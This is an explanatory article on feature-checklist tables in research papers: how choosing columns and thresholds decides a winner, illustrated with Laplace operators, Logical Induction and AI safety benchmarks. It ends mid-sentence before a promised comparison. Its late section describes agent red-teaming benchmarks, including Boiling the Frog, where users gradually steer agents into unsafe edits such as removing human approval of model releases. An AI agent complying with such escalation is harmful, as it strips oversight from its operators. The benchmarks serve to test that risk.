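# Feature-checklist tables in interpretability and AI safety papers

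## What a feature-checklist table is and what it argues

A feature-checklist table compares methods or benchmarks by marking whether each has certain properties, usually with a tick for yes and a cross for no. Authors tend to put one near the start of a paper, where they describe earlier work and explain what their own work adds. Such tables appear in many parts of computer science, including AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, and interpretability, which studies what neural networks compute internally.

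Suppose a research team has built a method called Dogwood for finding which information inside a language model shapes its answers. Their paper might contain the following table, in which all four methods are fictitious.

| Method | Needs no labelled examples | Tests cause and effect | Runs on large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Birch | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cedar | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Dogwood (ours) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

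Each row stands for a method, and each column for a property that a good method supposedly needs. Many authors call these properties desiderata (singular: desideratum). Each cell shows whether the authors judge that the method has the property. The bottom row, or own row, is for the method that the paper introduces. In a paper about a new benchmark, the rows are benchmarks and the own row is the new one. Dogwood doesn't need labelled examples, so it would have received a cross under the heading "Needs labelled examples". The team put the heading in the negative so that a tick would be favourable in every column.

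A results table can look much like a checklist table, but its cells hold measurements, such as the share of test questions that each method got right. Authors can fill a checklist table by reading, whereas a results table requires someone to run the methods, and the new one may perform worse. Newman, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction when they collected literature-review tables, whose rows are papers and whose columns are aspects on which the papers differ. They excluded every column with decimal numbers or formulas because, they reasoned, experimental values cannot come from the text of the cited papers alone. Some ticks in a checklist table may also depend on measurements. For example, a tick under "Runs on large models" may rest on a measurement and a threshold that the table doesn't show.

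### The inference and the idea of dominance

A reader who takes the invented table at face value will conclude that Dogwood is the only method with nothing missing, and that it is therefore needed, or better than the earlier methods. Alec Jacobson, a computer graphics researcher who has published such charts himself, says that by convention, authors declare their new method the winner if it has all or most of the features. He calls the charts "a visually compelling way to make a categorical argument", and points out that authors can make the same argument in the prose of an introduction.

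If the table includes all the relevant earlier methods and every mark is right, it follows that no existing method has this combination of properties. This is the weaker conclusion, that Dogwood is "needed". The stronger conclusion, that Dogwood is "better" and people should prefer it, also depends on whether the three columns cover what matters to them.

Dominance makes the stronger conclusion persuasive. One row dominates another if it has every property the other has and at least one more. Birch dominates Alder, because both run on large models and only Birch tests cause and effect. Neither Birch nor Cedar dominates the other, because each has a property the other lacks, but Dogwood dominates Alder, Birch and Cedar.

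Dominance is attractive because it avoids an argument about priorities. One way to score a method is to give each column a positive weight for its importance and add up the weights of the columns where the method has a tick. Birch then beats Cedar if running on large models weighs more than doing without labelled examples, and loses if it weighs less, so sensible people can disagree about which is better. Dogwood beats both whatever the weights are, because its score includes every weight in each of their scores plus one more. If a paper's own method has a tick in every column, it dominates any method with at least one cross. The authors therefore need to find only one fault in each rival, and the fault can differ from rival to rival.

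Even so, a dominant method isn't always the better choice. Someone who works only with small models can give the last column zero weight, which leaves Cedar and Dogwood tied. Dogwood might also be slower than Cedar, or wrong more often, and no column would show it. Dominance depends on which columns the table includes, and Jacobson calls it desiderata hacking when authors choose those columns after they know what their method can do.

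### The gap in earlier work

Researchers were making this kind of case long before anyone put it into ticks and crosses. The linguist John Swales's Create a Research Space model describes the introductions of research articles as a sequence of three moves. *Typical Research Genre Structure*, a University of Massachusetts writing guide, outlines them. The author first establishes a territory by claiming that the topic is central or by reviewing earlier research, then establishes a niche, for instance by indicating a gap, and finally occupies the niche by announcing the present research. *Research Article Introductions in Cultural Studies*, which summarises Swales's 1990 account, lists some of the words that signal a gap, including "no", "little", and verbs such as "fail" and "overlook".

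A checklist table makes all three moves at once. The upper rows review earlier research, the crosses mark the gap, and the paper's own row presents the work that fills it. The crosses also let writers indicate that Cedar fails to run on large models without having to spell it out, which would be awkward when the criticism is of named colleagues.

In Swales's model, an author can also make a niche by disputing an earlier claim, raising a question or continuing a tradition. Yayli and Canagarajah (2014), in *A Missing Move and an Emergent Step*, analysed introductions in two journals of writing research and found that establishing a niche was the least frequent of the three moves. So an author can justify a paper without showing that earlier work fell short, and using a grid to show this is a convention of particular fields.

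Comparison tables have other uses as well. Padmakumar, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Setting The Table with Intent*, wanted a language model to infer the purpose behind existing literature-review tables, and their instructions to it listed seven things that such tables do:

- highlight gaps that the current study addresses
- place the study in its wider scientific context
- compare methodologies, and show why the paper's own choice is more robust or better suited
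- demonstrate novelty
- assess whether results agree across studies
- simplify complex information
- support the literature review, and with it the case that the study is needed

The researchers wrote the list to brief a model and did not base it on a survey of authors, but it still shows how experienced paper writers explain what these tables are for. Four of the seven entries (gaps, methodology, novelty and the need for the study) are about using a table to argue for the paper that contains it. A table meant for checking whether results agree, or for making a large literature easier to grasp, doesn't need a row for the paper itself. Padmakumar and colleagues add that several sets of columns can be valid for the same papers, and that the right set depends on what the author wants the table to do. For example, one reasonable table for two graph theory papers compares their algorithms, and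 another compares their data.

### How common the tables are

Nobody seems to have counted feature-checklist tables. The largest relevant collection is ArxivDIGESTables, which Newman and colleagues built to test whether language models can write literature-review tables. They extracted about 2.5 million tables of every kind from about 800,000 arXiv papers posted between April 2007 and November 2023. They kept 2,228 tables from 1,723 papers, most of them in computer science. The typical table is small, with a median of three papers and three columns.

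Newman and colleagues also used simple rules to sort the 7,634 columns by type. Yes-or-no columns, the kind that hold ticks and crosses, made up 5.8%. Another 35.5% were categorical, with values such as "open" and "proprietary", which can convey the same information as a tick and a cross. The rest held names, numbers or free text.

The 5.8% is a share of columns, about 443 of them, and not the share of tables that are checklists. If these yes-or-no columns were clustered 13 to a table, the most that the largest table allows, under 2% of the tables would contain one. If each were in a different table, a fifth of the tables would, though a table with only one such column is hardly a checklist.

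The collection also doesn't represent the tables that authors publish. Newman and colleagues wanted clean material, so they discarded tables for reasons unrelated to how common they are, such as a layout the software misread, a cited paper with no freely available full text, or a header that ran over two lines. An early filter for length, citations and minimum size cut the 2.5 million to about 211,000. Matching rows to papers left 47,876, and later checks removed most of those. The ban on formulas may also have removed some tick columns, since authors often typeset a tick as a mathematical symbol, although some ticks survived.

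Authors cite the earlier methods in a table but seldom cite themselves for the method they are introducing, so Newman and colleagues assumed that a row without a citation referred to the paper itself. In the last round of filtering, they dropped every table with such a row to avoid badly formatted tables. The final collection therefore excludes the standard form of the feature-checklist table almost automatically, and it cannot be used to measure how often the paper's own row wins. They also released a looser collection of 22,283 tables, which allows one uncited row per table. No study, including theirs, appears to have counted own-row wins in that collection, although it would be possible.

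A second corpus is no more helpful. In *Towards a Novel Classification of Table Types in Scholarly Publications*, He, Borisova and Rehm labelled 13,301 tables from 2022 computational linguistics papers by layout, for example by whether the headers form a hierarchy. They chose not to use an older scheme that sorts tables by their role in a paper's story. About 3% of the tables had cells containing something other than text, but it is unclear whether a tick counts as text. A single annotator did all the labelling.

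### How readers respond

There also seem to be no experiments on what researchers or reviewers conclude from a tick-and-cross table in a paper. The closest studies are in consumer psychology and apply only by analogy.

The layout of a comparison table can change how people judge a product even when the information stays the same. Choi and Myer (2012), in *The Effect of Product Positioning in a Comparison Table on Consumers' Evaluation*, showed 77 students an advertisement that compared the painkiller Tylenol with an invented generic brand on five points, including price and active ingredients. Students rated the generic's value at 8.38 on a nine-point scale when it was in the right-hand column and 7.73 when it was in the left-hand column. A car advertisement with three competitors produced a similar shift among 39 students. These samples are small, and the experiments varied only the sponsoring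 brand's position and, in a third study, the tone of the text. Choi and Myer did not test the bottom row, where papers usually list their own method.

Consistent marking makes a table quicker to use. Morii, Ideno and colleagues (2017), in *Qualitatively Coherent Representation Makes Decision-Making Easier with Binary-Colored Multi-Attribute Tables*, had students choose among five audio players from grids of black and white cells, and tracked the eye movements of the 17 whose data they analysed. In some grids black meant a larger quantity, which is good for battery life and bad for price. In others black always meant the better value, and with these grids the students chose faster and their eyes went to the black cells. A checklist table in which every tick marks an advantage has the same design. Faster choices are not necessarily worse, and the study did not measure whether the format made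 the students overconfident.

The most relevant finding is that people give more weight to attributes they have just read about, which suggests that a table's columns can influence which features readers consider important. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, gave 171 students a description of a bicycle that covered one of two sets of four attributes. One set included frame strength and cornering, and the other included weight and warranty. The students then listed the attributes they thought mattered most in judging any bicycle. On average, they listed 2.25 attributes from the set they had read about and 1.23 from the other set.

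Expertise seemed to protect people. The 18 students who knew a lot about bicycles listed 2.22 and 1.78, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, although a test with so few people could easily have missed a real one. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues also report a weaker effect when participants thought about their criteria beforehand, or when they saw a second product described by different attributes. Reviewers are experts and may well arrive with their own criteria, but a checklist table describes every method by the same attributes, so it doesn't offer that contrast. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) also starts from the finding that people usually overlook missing information unless something alerts them to it. Its second experiment alerts participants by having them rate all the attributes, including the omitted ones, before they judge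 the product.

### Terms from interpretability

A few interpretability terms recur in the rows and columns of these tables. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally. They change with every input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training. Researchers can record activations and overwrite some of them partway through a computation to see whether the output changes. A heading such as "Tests cause and effect" would normally refer to this kind of intervention.

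A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out a particular task, such as working out which of two people a sentence refers to. To test this, they replace the activations everywhere outside the circuit, for instance with averages over many inputs, and compare the output with that of the whole model. The circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the whole model's output. Faithfulness alone can't show that a circuit is the right one, because the entire network would also score perfectly. For an ordinary trained model, there is no known correct circuit to compare it with.

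A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the strength of that feature on the present input. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once, so most of the f values are zero. The hope is that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a particular city, which individual components of a network often do not.

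A baseline is an existing or simple method that researchers compare a new one against. For a sparse autoencoder meant to detect harmful requests, a reasonable baseline would be a plain classifier trained on the same activations. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different teams can compare their results. The authors may never have run the earlier methods in a checklist table, even though those methods can look like baselines.

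## How the choice of columns can decide the winner

Reviewers of a checklist table know to look for missing rows, which are earlier methods that the table omits. Jacobson suggests that a missing column may be more insidious. A reviewer who knows the field can name an omitted method, but has to think of an omitted property without any prompt from the table.

His argument starts from the order in which research tends to happen. A team stumbles on an interesting algorithm, O, and finds by playing with it that it has three attractive properties. Wondering whether to publish, they look up the comparable algorithms A, B and C, and none of them has all three. A table of features 1 to 3 therefore gives O the only full row. Now suppose that someone brings up a fourth feature, which the team had never considered:

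| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| O | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

O still dominates A, which also lacks feature 4. It no longer dominates B or C, because both have feature 4 and O does not. The team could skip arguing about priorities when O dominated all three, but now it must decide how much feature 4 matters compared with feature 2 (for B) or feature 3 (for C).

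In general, a new column ends O's dominance over a rival exactly when O has a cross in that column and the rival has a tick. A team can therefore keep its method's row dominant just by leaving out properties that its method lacks and some rival has.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Jacobson argues that researchers tend to stop looking for columns once they have enough to rule out the earlier methods and give the new one full marks. They then present the columns as goals that came before the method, when the method came first. Stopping early can also hurt a good method. A team that finds a rival with all three features might abandon its paper, even though a fourth feature would have shown a real advantage.

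### The comparison with p-hacking

Jacobson compares desiderata hacking to p-hacking in statistics, where a researcher runs many tests and reports one that came out significant. By convention, a result is significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Someone who runs twenty independent tests where no effect exists has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result. In both practices, people try several options, keep a favourable one and write it up as though they had planned it. They can do so in good faith, and the reader doesn't see the options they dropped.

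The analogy with p-hacking is weaker when it comes to measuring the distortion. The 5% threshold is an error rate, and p-hacking raises the true rate above it. A statistician who knows that there were twenty tests can correct for them, for instance by dividing the threshold by twenty. A checklist table has no stated error rate because it doesn't test a hypothesis of "no difference". There is also no agreed pool of possible columns, so nobody can calculate a correction.

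The two also go wrong in different ways. A p-hacked finding is often false, and a repeat of the experiment on fresh data will tend to expose it. In a table with hacked columns every mark may be correct, and a reader who checks each cell will find no mistake. (Jacobson had a mark in one of his own tables disproved, but his argument here doesn't depend on wrong marks.)

Choosing a column late is also not always a fault, because working with a new method can show people that they want a property they hadn't thought of before. Researchers who form a hypothesis after seeing their data can test it on new data, but no such experiment shows whether a property is important. To show that, they need to argue from what people will use the method for.

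### A worked calculation

Real tables have no error rate, but an invented example can show how much freedom a team has to favor its own method by choosing the columns. Suppose there are ten properties a good method might have, and each of eight existing methods has each property with probability 1/2, independently. A team introduces a method with exactly five of the ten properties, which is the average for the existing methods.

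If the team lists only those five properties, its own row is full by construction. A given rival matches it with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The chance that none of the eight does so is

(1 − 1/32)⁸ ≈ 0.78.

An average method therefore has a 78% chance of dominating the entire field, with every mark in the table correct.

Now suppose someone had drawn five of the ten properties at random as columns before the team began. Only one of the 252 possible sets gives the new method a full row. The chance of a full row that no rival matches is 0.78/252, or about 0.3%.

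With all ten columns in the table, the new method dominates a rival only if the rival has none of the five properties the new method lacks and is missing at least one of the five the new method has. That happens about 3% of the time. The new method has a 22% chance of dominating at least one of its eight rivals, and less than one chance in a trillion of dominating all of them.

The rivals could all choose their columns the same way. On average, two of the eight have exactly five properties, and a table listing either one's five would give it about an 80% chance of having the only full row. Another three have six or more properties, and their chances would be higher, at about 90% with six columns. So this field could easily produce half a dozen papers with accurate tables and a different winner in each.

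The 0.3% figure isn't a fair estimate for a team that set five goals at the start and then worked until its method met them. That team would deserve its full row of checkmarks. But its table would look the same as that of a team that chose its columns afterwards, which is one reason Jacobson suggests that researchers write down their goals in advance, at least informally.

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the 78% can become much higher or lower. Suppose that each rival is equally likely to be strong, with each property at probability 0.8, or weak, with each at 0.2. Each property is still present half the time overall, but a rival now has all five about 16% of the time, and the new method's chance of having the only full row falls to 24%. If the five properties always occur together, they amount to a single property and the chance is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. Choosing columns therefore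 does less to make a new method stand out in a field where good methods tend to be good at everything.

Similarity among the rivals has the opposite effect. If all eight were variants of one earlier method and had the same properties, the new method would have only one row to beat, and its chance would be 31/32, or 97%. Trade-offs between properties also raise the chance. If two of the five properties have never occurred together in an earlier method, no rival can match the new row. The table may then show a real achievement, since the new method combines properties that seemed incompatible.

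Rare properties are especially useful to a team looking for columns. If one of the five listed properties is found in only about one rival in ten, and the other four are as common as before, the chance that no rival has all five rises from 78% to 95%. A property that no rival has guarantees this by itself, and authors can usually find one by naming a column after the new idea in their own method. A similar complaint appears in *On the merits of stoplight (yes/maybe/no) comparison tables*, a forum thread among users of the programming language Julia. One participant wrote that very detailed feature lists start to feel as if the person who made the table had listed every implementation detail of a favourite option. Another replied that they love comparison tables, long ones included.

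All these figures also give the ten properties equal weight. If users care about one property more than the other nine together, and the new method lacks it, a rival with only that property is the better choice. Some important properties may never become columns. In the same thread, a contributor who had helped compare the Julia package Agents.jl with competing software said that the team considered it the simplest tool for the job, but that simplicity is hard to turn into an objective "has feature" entry.

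### The ugly duckling theorem

It might seem that authors could avoid the problem by including every possible column. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, which he published in 1969, explains why that fails. With three methods there are only eight possible patterns of ticks and crosses that a column can have, and this table includes all of them:

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
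| Alder | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Birch | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cedar | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |

Every method has four ticks. Any two methods agree in exactly half of the columns, as Alder and Birch do in columns 1, 2, 7 and 8. The same holds for any number of methods. Flipping only Alder's mark in any column gives another column in the table, and Alder and Birch agree in exactly one of those two columns. The whole table divides into such pairs, so they agree in half of it.

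Most of the eight columns would have odd headings. But if a few basic properties are enough to distinguish the methods, people can write a heading for every pattern by combining those properties with "and", "or" and "not". Watanabe named the theorem after Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling" because, if we measure similarity by counting shared properties, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

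The philosopher Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, argues that the theorem alone doesn't establish this conclusion, which he finds absurd. The conclusion also requires assuming that every possible description picks out a property and that similarity depends only on how many properties two things do and don't share. Blumson accepts the first assumption but rejects the second, holding that shared properties contribute to similarity according to how natural or important they are.

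Applied to checklist tables, the theorem implies that counting ticks is uninformative until someone has restricted or weighted the columns (leaving a column out gives it a weight of zero). One row also cannot dominate another until someone has decided which properties to include and which answer is favourable, because the full set of columns includes the opposite of each one. Wherever Alder has a tick and Birch a cross, another column has the marks reversed.

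A person's task can make some sets of weights better than others. Someone who has to analyse a large model has a reason to care about "Runs on large models" and no reason to care about a heading like "Tests cause and effect or else needs labelled examples". The theorem isn't about tasks, so it is no evidence that all comparison tables are arbitrary or that authors choose their columns badly.

Blumson points out that having three sides and having three angles shouldn't count as two similarities between triangles, because every shape with one has the other. A table with separate columns for "Unsupervised" and "Needs no labelled examples" would probably list the same property twice. The duplicate column can't change which rows dominate, but it makes an advantage look twice as large to anyone who counts ticks.

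Authors can also merge properties. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated his duckling and Nelson Goodman's "grue" as examples of the same kind of relativity, rooted in logic and language. "Grue" applies to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, so one short word covers a complicated condition. A heading such as "Scalable causal testing" likewise sounds like one property but contains two, and a method with only one of them gets the same cross as a method with neither.

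### A column added late: discrete Laplace operators

Jacobson's main historical example comes from computer graphics. Programs usually represent a three-dimensional shape as a mesh of triangles, and many of them rely on a Laplace operator, which compares the value at each point with the values around it. Smoothing a bumpy surface is a typical use. On a mesh, the operator has the form

(Lu)ᵢ = Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

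where uᵢ is the value at corner i, and ωᵢⱼ is the weight that corner j receives in the calculation for corner i. Researchers had proposed many ways to set the weights. Wardetzky, Mathur and colleagues (2007), in *Discrete Laplace operators*, compared four kinds. They took their columns mainly from the properties of the smooth Laplace operator, the version that mathematicians define on ideal surfaces with no triangles. Four of the properties are central to the story:

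- **Symmetry:** corner j has the same weight in the calculation for i as i has in the calculation for j.
- **Linear precision:** on a flat mesh, the operator gives zero at every interior corner when the values change at a constant rate across the plane.
- **Positive weights:** no weight is negative, and each corner has at least one positive weight. In a simulation of heat, this ensures that heat flows from hot to cold.
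- **Locality:** a weight is zero unless an edge of the mesh joins the two corners.

The published table has two further columns. With those left out and locality moved to the end, it looks like this:

| Operator | Symmetry | Linear precision | Positive weights | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Combinatorial | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cotan | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Intrinsic Delaunay | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

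According to Jacobson, the original research had neither the bottom row nor the locality column. Each of the three remaining operators lacked one of the three remaining properties, and the paper's premise was that no operator had all three. Before publication, friends at Caltech told the authors about a new method they were about to publish for constructing intrinsic Delaunay Laplacians, which have all three properties. The authors then added locality, which these Laplacians lack. Jacobson heard this from one of the authors and says he is retelling it from memory, so the details may be off. The published paper credits the intrinsic Delaunay operator to a 2005 preprint by Alexander Bobenko and Boris Springborn. It also cites a forthcoming article on an algorithm for constructing the triangulation, which may be the work Jacobson's source meant.

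Wardetzky and colleagues also prove that some meshes admit no operator with all four properties. Without that proof, their choice of properties would be a clear case of desiderata hacking. The proof turns each edge of a flat mesh through 90 degrees and scales it by its weight. Linear precision guarantees that the turned edges around each interior corner form a closed loop, and symmetry guarantees that neighbouring loops fit together. The result is a second diagram with edges perpendicular to those of the mesh. If the weights are also positive, an earlier theorem by Franz Aurenhammer shows that the mesh must be "regular", which roughly means that it is the flat projection of a convex surface made of triangles. Wardetzky and colleagues give an example of a mesh that is not regular.

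Jacobson summarises the theorem as a proof that no method could ever have all four features. More precisely, no method can have them all on every mesh, since regular flat meshes do allow such an operator. The proof makes the table useful regardless of when the authors thought of locality. Four rows with one cross each show only that nobody has found a perfect operator yet, whereas the theorem shows that nobody will find one that works on every mesh. It also explains why people with different applications had settled on different operators.

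It doesn't show that users need locality. Wardetzky and colleagues had a reasonable case for requiring it, because the smooth operator is also local, meaning that changing a value far from a point doesn't affect the result there. They also considered a looser definition that would use the edges of the Delaunay triangulation instead of those of the original mesh, and the intrinsic Delaunay operator would meet it. But they objected that the operator would still fail another reasonable test, because no fixed-size neighbourhood in the original mesh is always large enough to compute the weights at a corner. They conjectured that every similar repair would also fail this test.

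Jacobson says that enthusiasm for the theorem faded somewhat years later, when people argued that locality on the mesh matters less than locality on the surface itself. The intrinsic Delaunay operator is local on the surface and needs little extra computation on typical meshes. He cites *Geometry Processing with Intrinsic Triangulations*, a course text by Sharp, Gillespie and Crane (2021). They say the operator's key benefit is that it depends only on the surface's shape, not on the quality of the triangles used to represent it, and that finding the new triangulation generally takes milliseconds. For someone with a badly triangulated model, that benefit could easily outweigh a cross in the locality column.

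The newer approach also has drawbacks that could be columns. Sharp and colleagues note that it produces a set of edge lengths and connections, whereas some programs need an ordinary mesh with positions in space. *Perfect Laplacians for Polygon Meshes* (2015) describes an algorithm that finds an operator with all the important properties for any polygon mesh. The algorithm preserves the connections between corners but may have to move the corners, so it would get a cross in a column headed "Leaves the shape unchanged".

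### Columns from earlier literature: *Logical Induction*

Authors have less freedom if they take their columns from other people. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, did this. It is about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it hasn't had time to settle, such as the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as confident of a consequence as of the statement it follows from, and a true mathematical claim follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2.

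Their solution treats each claim as a share that pays one dollar if the claim is true, and each probability as the price of that share. The main requirement is that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices without risking unlimited losses. They proved that a computable algorithm can meet this requirement.

The paper lists 17 numbered desiderata and gives a verdict on each, which is what one row of a checklist table would contain, though it has no grid of ticks. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that researchers in the area often list properties that a good reasoner should have because nobody agrees on what would count as a solution. They trace most of their own 17 to earlier writers. For example, they credit the statistician I. J. Good (1950) with approximate consistency, and the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka (1962) with the idea that someone who knows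 a thing should know that she knows it.

The algorithm meets the first 12. It is computable, and its probabilities are approximately consistent along the way and fully consistent in the limit. It learns statistical patterns (giving about 10% to "this digit is a 7" when the digit is too hard to compute), is well calibrated, and avoids certainty about claims that nobody can prove or disprove. It also gives some probability to every consistent theory that a computer could list, matches an ideal predictor in the limit, approximately follows Bayes' theorem, knows its own current beliefs, trusts its future ones, and resists exploitation by efficient traders. The paper is equally explicit about the other five:

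| Desideratum | What it asks for | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 13. Gaifman inductivity | Approach certainty in a universal claim as confirmed examples approach all cases | Not met, and impossible alongside others that the algorithm meets |
| 14. Efficiency | Run fast enough for practical use | Not met |
| 15. Decision rationality | Direct effort at the claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
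| 16. Counterpossible questions | Give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true | Unclear |
| 17. Old evidence | Let known facts count in favour of a new theory that explains them | Unclear, met in a weak sense |

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no method can satisfy every desideratum, because none can be computable, consistent in the limit and Gaifman inductive at once. They still listed Gaifman inductivity as the thirteenth desideratum and named its advocates, although their method would have looked better if they had left it out. Nate Soares, a co-author, had argued for the sixteenth in earlier work.

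The 12 successes are also better evidence than 12 ticks would normally be. If a team builds in each property separately, a full row of ticks shows only that it did what it set out to do. Here the team designed the algorithm to meet only two of the desiderata, computability and resistance to exploitation, and then proved that the other ten follow. Other people had proposed most of those ten long before.

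Authors who take their criteria from the literature still have some choice. Garrabrant and colleagues say they collected "a variety" of the many proposed desiderata, and a different selection would have produced a different score. They also had to turn informal desiderata into precise theorems, which can usually be done in more than one way. They concede that there is ample room to disagree about how well the algorithm does on some items, because several guarantees hold only in the limit or take effect very slowly. They list self-knowledge as a success but doubt that it is clearly desirable.

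The selection did change when the team published a shorter version. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists only the 12 desiderata that the algorithm satisfies, out of 17 in the full paper. Four of the other five (efficiency, decision-making, counterpossible questions and old evidence) appear as drawbacks or open questions in the closing discussion, and the fifth, Gaifman inductivity, is dropped from the list. The team explains that it abridged the paper for lack of space and refers readers to the full one. Even so, the arrangement resembles a pattern that Jacobson complains about, in which the impressive list comes near the front and the missing features appear only in the last paragraphs.

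## How cells are filled, with safety benchmark tables as the example

After choosing the columns, a team has to decide what goes in each cell. For the heading "Runs on large models" in the invented table, the team has to define "runs" and choose a threshold for "large". "Runs" could mean that someone once got the method to work on a large model, or that it finishes in a reasonable time on ordinary hardware. The team then needs evidence about each method, which might come from its own tests, an experiment in the original paper or one sentence in the abstract.

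Some cells need an entry other than yes or no. "Partly" is accurate when a method runs on large models of only one type, and "unknown" is accurate when its paper never mentions large models. A cross in the second case would present missing information as a fault in the method.

The threshold alone can decide the outcome. Suppose these are the largest models on which anyone has run the four fictitious methods, measured by their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network):

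| Method | Largest model | Threshold of 6 billion | Threshold of 7 billion | Threshold of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70 billion | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Birch | 13 billion | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cedar | 6.9 billion | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Dogwood (ours) | 7.1 billion | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

With a threshold of 7 billion, Dogwood gets a tick and Cedar a cross, although their models differ in size by only 3%. Alder has run on a model ten times the size of Dogwood's and gets the same tick. Cedar has ticks in both other columns, so only this cell separates it from Dogwood. Both would have a full row if the threshold were 6 billion. If it were 10 billion, neither would, and Dogwood would no longer dominate any rival. Dogwood has the only full row if the threshold is above 6.9 billion and no higher than 7.1 billion.

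Chance also affects marks that depend on a measured score. Suppose "Reliable" means succeeding in at least 80% of 50 trials. A method with 41 successes gets a tick and one with 39 gets a cross. But if two methods both have a true success rate of 80%, their results will differ by two or more successes about 70% of the time.

Half-ticks and graded ticks, such as those in the Patchscopes table in the next section, keep more information than plain ticks. They also need more thresholds, since someone has to separate "partly" from both "yes" and "no".

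### The table in *Boiling the Frog*

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 157 simulated office conversations for testing AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions. Typically, a user asks for harmless edits to some files and later makes a dangerous request, such as to drop the rule that a human must approve each release of an AI model. The agent fails if it leaves a file in an unsafe state, whatever it tells the user. Across nine models, 44.4% of these attacks succeeded.

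The paper's checklist table compares the benchmark with 33 others. Bisconti and colleagues use a blank instead of a cross, and they state their criteria, which many authors don't. A tick means that a feature is "central to the benchmark design", and the caption explains four of the five columns further:

| Column | What counts | Other benchmarks with a tick (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | No further explanation | 17 |
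| Multi-turn | A dialogue of several turns, or an agent taking several steps | 18 |
| Realistic environment | A test setting that runs code or keeps track of changes, such as tool interfaces, browsers or databases | 13 |
| Localised payload | The trigger for harm is in one prompt, turn, file or scored event, and not spread over a whole run | 15 |
| AI Act | The test turns regulatory categories into scenarios in which an agent can act | 0 |

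Boiling the Frog has all five ticks in its own table. Fourteen of the other benchmarks have a tick only for localised payload, and most of these put a question to a model and judge its answer. Another twelve are agentic, multi-turn and realistic but lack ticks for localised payload and the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. AgentHarm comes closest, with four ticks, and would tie with Boiling the Frog if the table had no AI Act column.

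That column's criterion rules out the 16 of the 33 benchmarks that aren't agentic, whatever use they make of regulation. One of them is AIR-Bench, which matches its prompts to risk categories derived from regulations and policies, as Bisconti and colleagues note in their text. It would have earned a tick in a column headed "Based on regulation".

"Central" is also a threshold, but one without a number. Of the 157 conversations in Boiling the Frog, 20 belong to the AI Act category and 30 to the category for the Act's code of practice on general-purpose models. Regulation helps organise the benchmark, so the tick is reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether a rival benchmark that devoted the same share of its tests to regulation would have got one.

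Boiling the Frog and OSWorld both get the realism tick, though their environments differ widely. OSWorld tests agents in real computer environments. In Boiling the Frog, the agent has three tools, for listing, reading and writing files, and no network access. Bisconti and colleagues chose this minimal setting to isolate one kind of failure, and they say that greater realism would require browsers, databases and messaging systems.

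A localised payload may not be an advantage. A test that spreads the danger over many steps measures a different risk, perhaps one that is harder to spot. The column describes a design choice, but a blank in it looks like a shortcoming when the paper's own row is full.

### Checking some of the cells

AgentHarm has four ticks, so it is the natural row to check. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has 110 basic tasks in which a user openly asks an agent for something harmful, such as finding a forger and ordering a fake passport. Each task requires two to eight tools, which are standalone functions that imitate things like web search and email but have no side effects. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that these synthetic tools make the tasks "easier and less realistic", and they treat the results as a proxy for harm.

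The tick for a realistic environment therefore fits poorly with AgentHarm's own paper, but it is defensible under the caption's definition, which includes tool interfaces. The multi-turn tick also depends on the definition, since the user makes one request and the agent then takes several steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues use "multi-turn" in the same broad way.

Another team's table has the opposite marks. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, compare their own agent benchmark with 24 earlier works on real-world tools, diversity of user intentions and interaction with users over several turns. Theirs is the only row with all three. Two benchmarks that appear in both papers come out like this:

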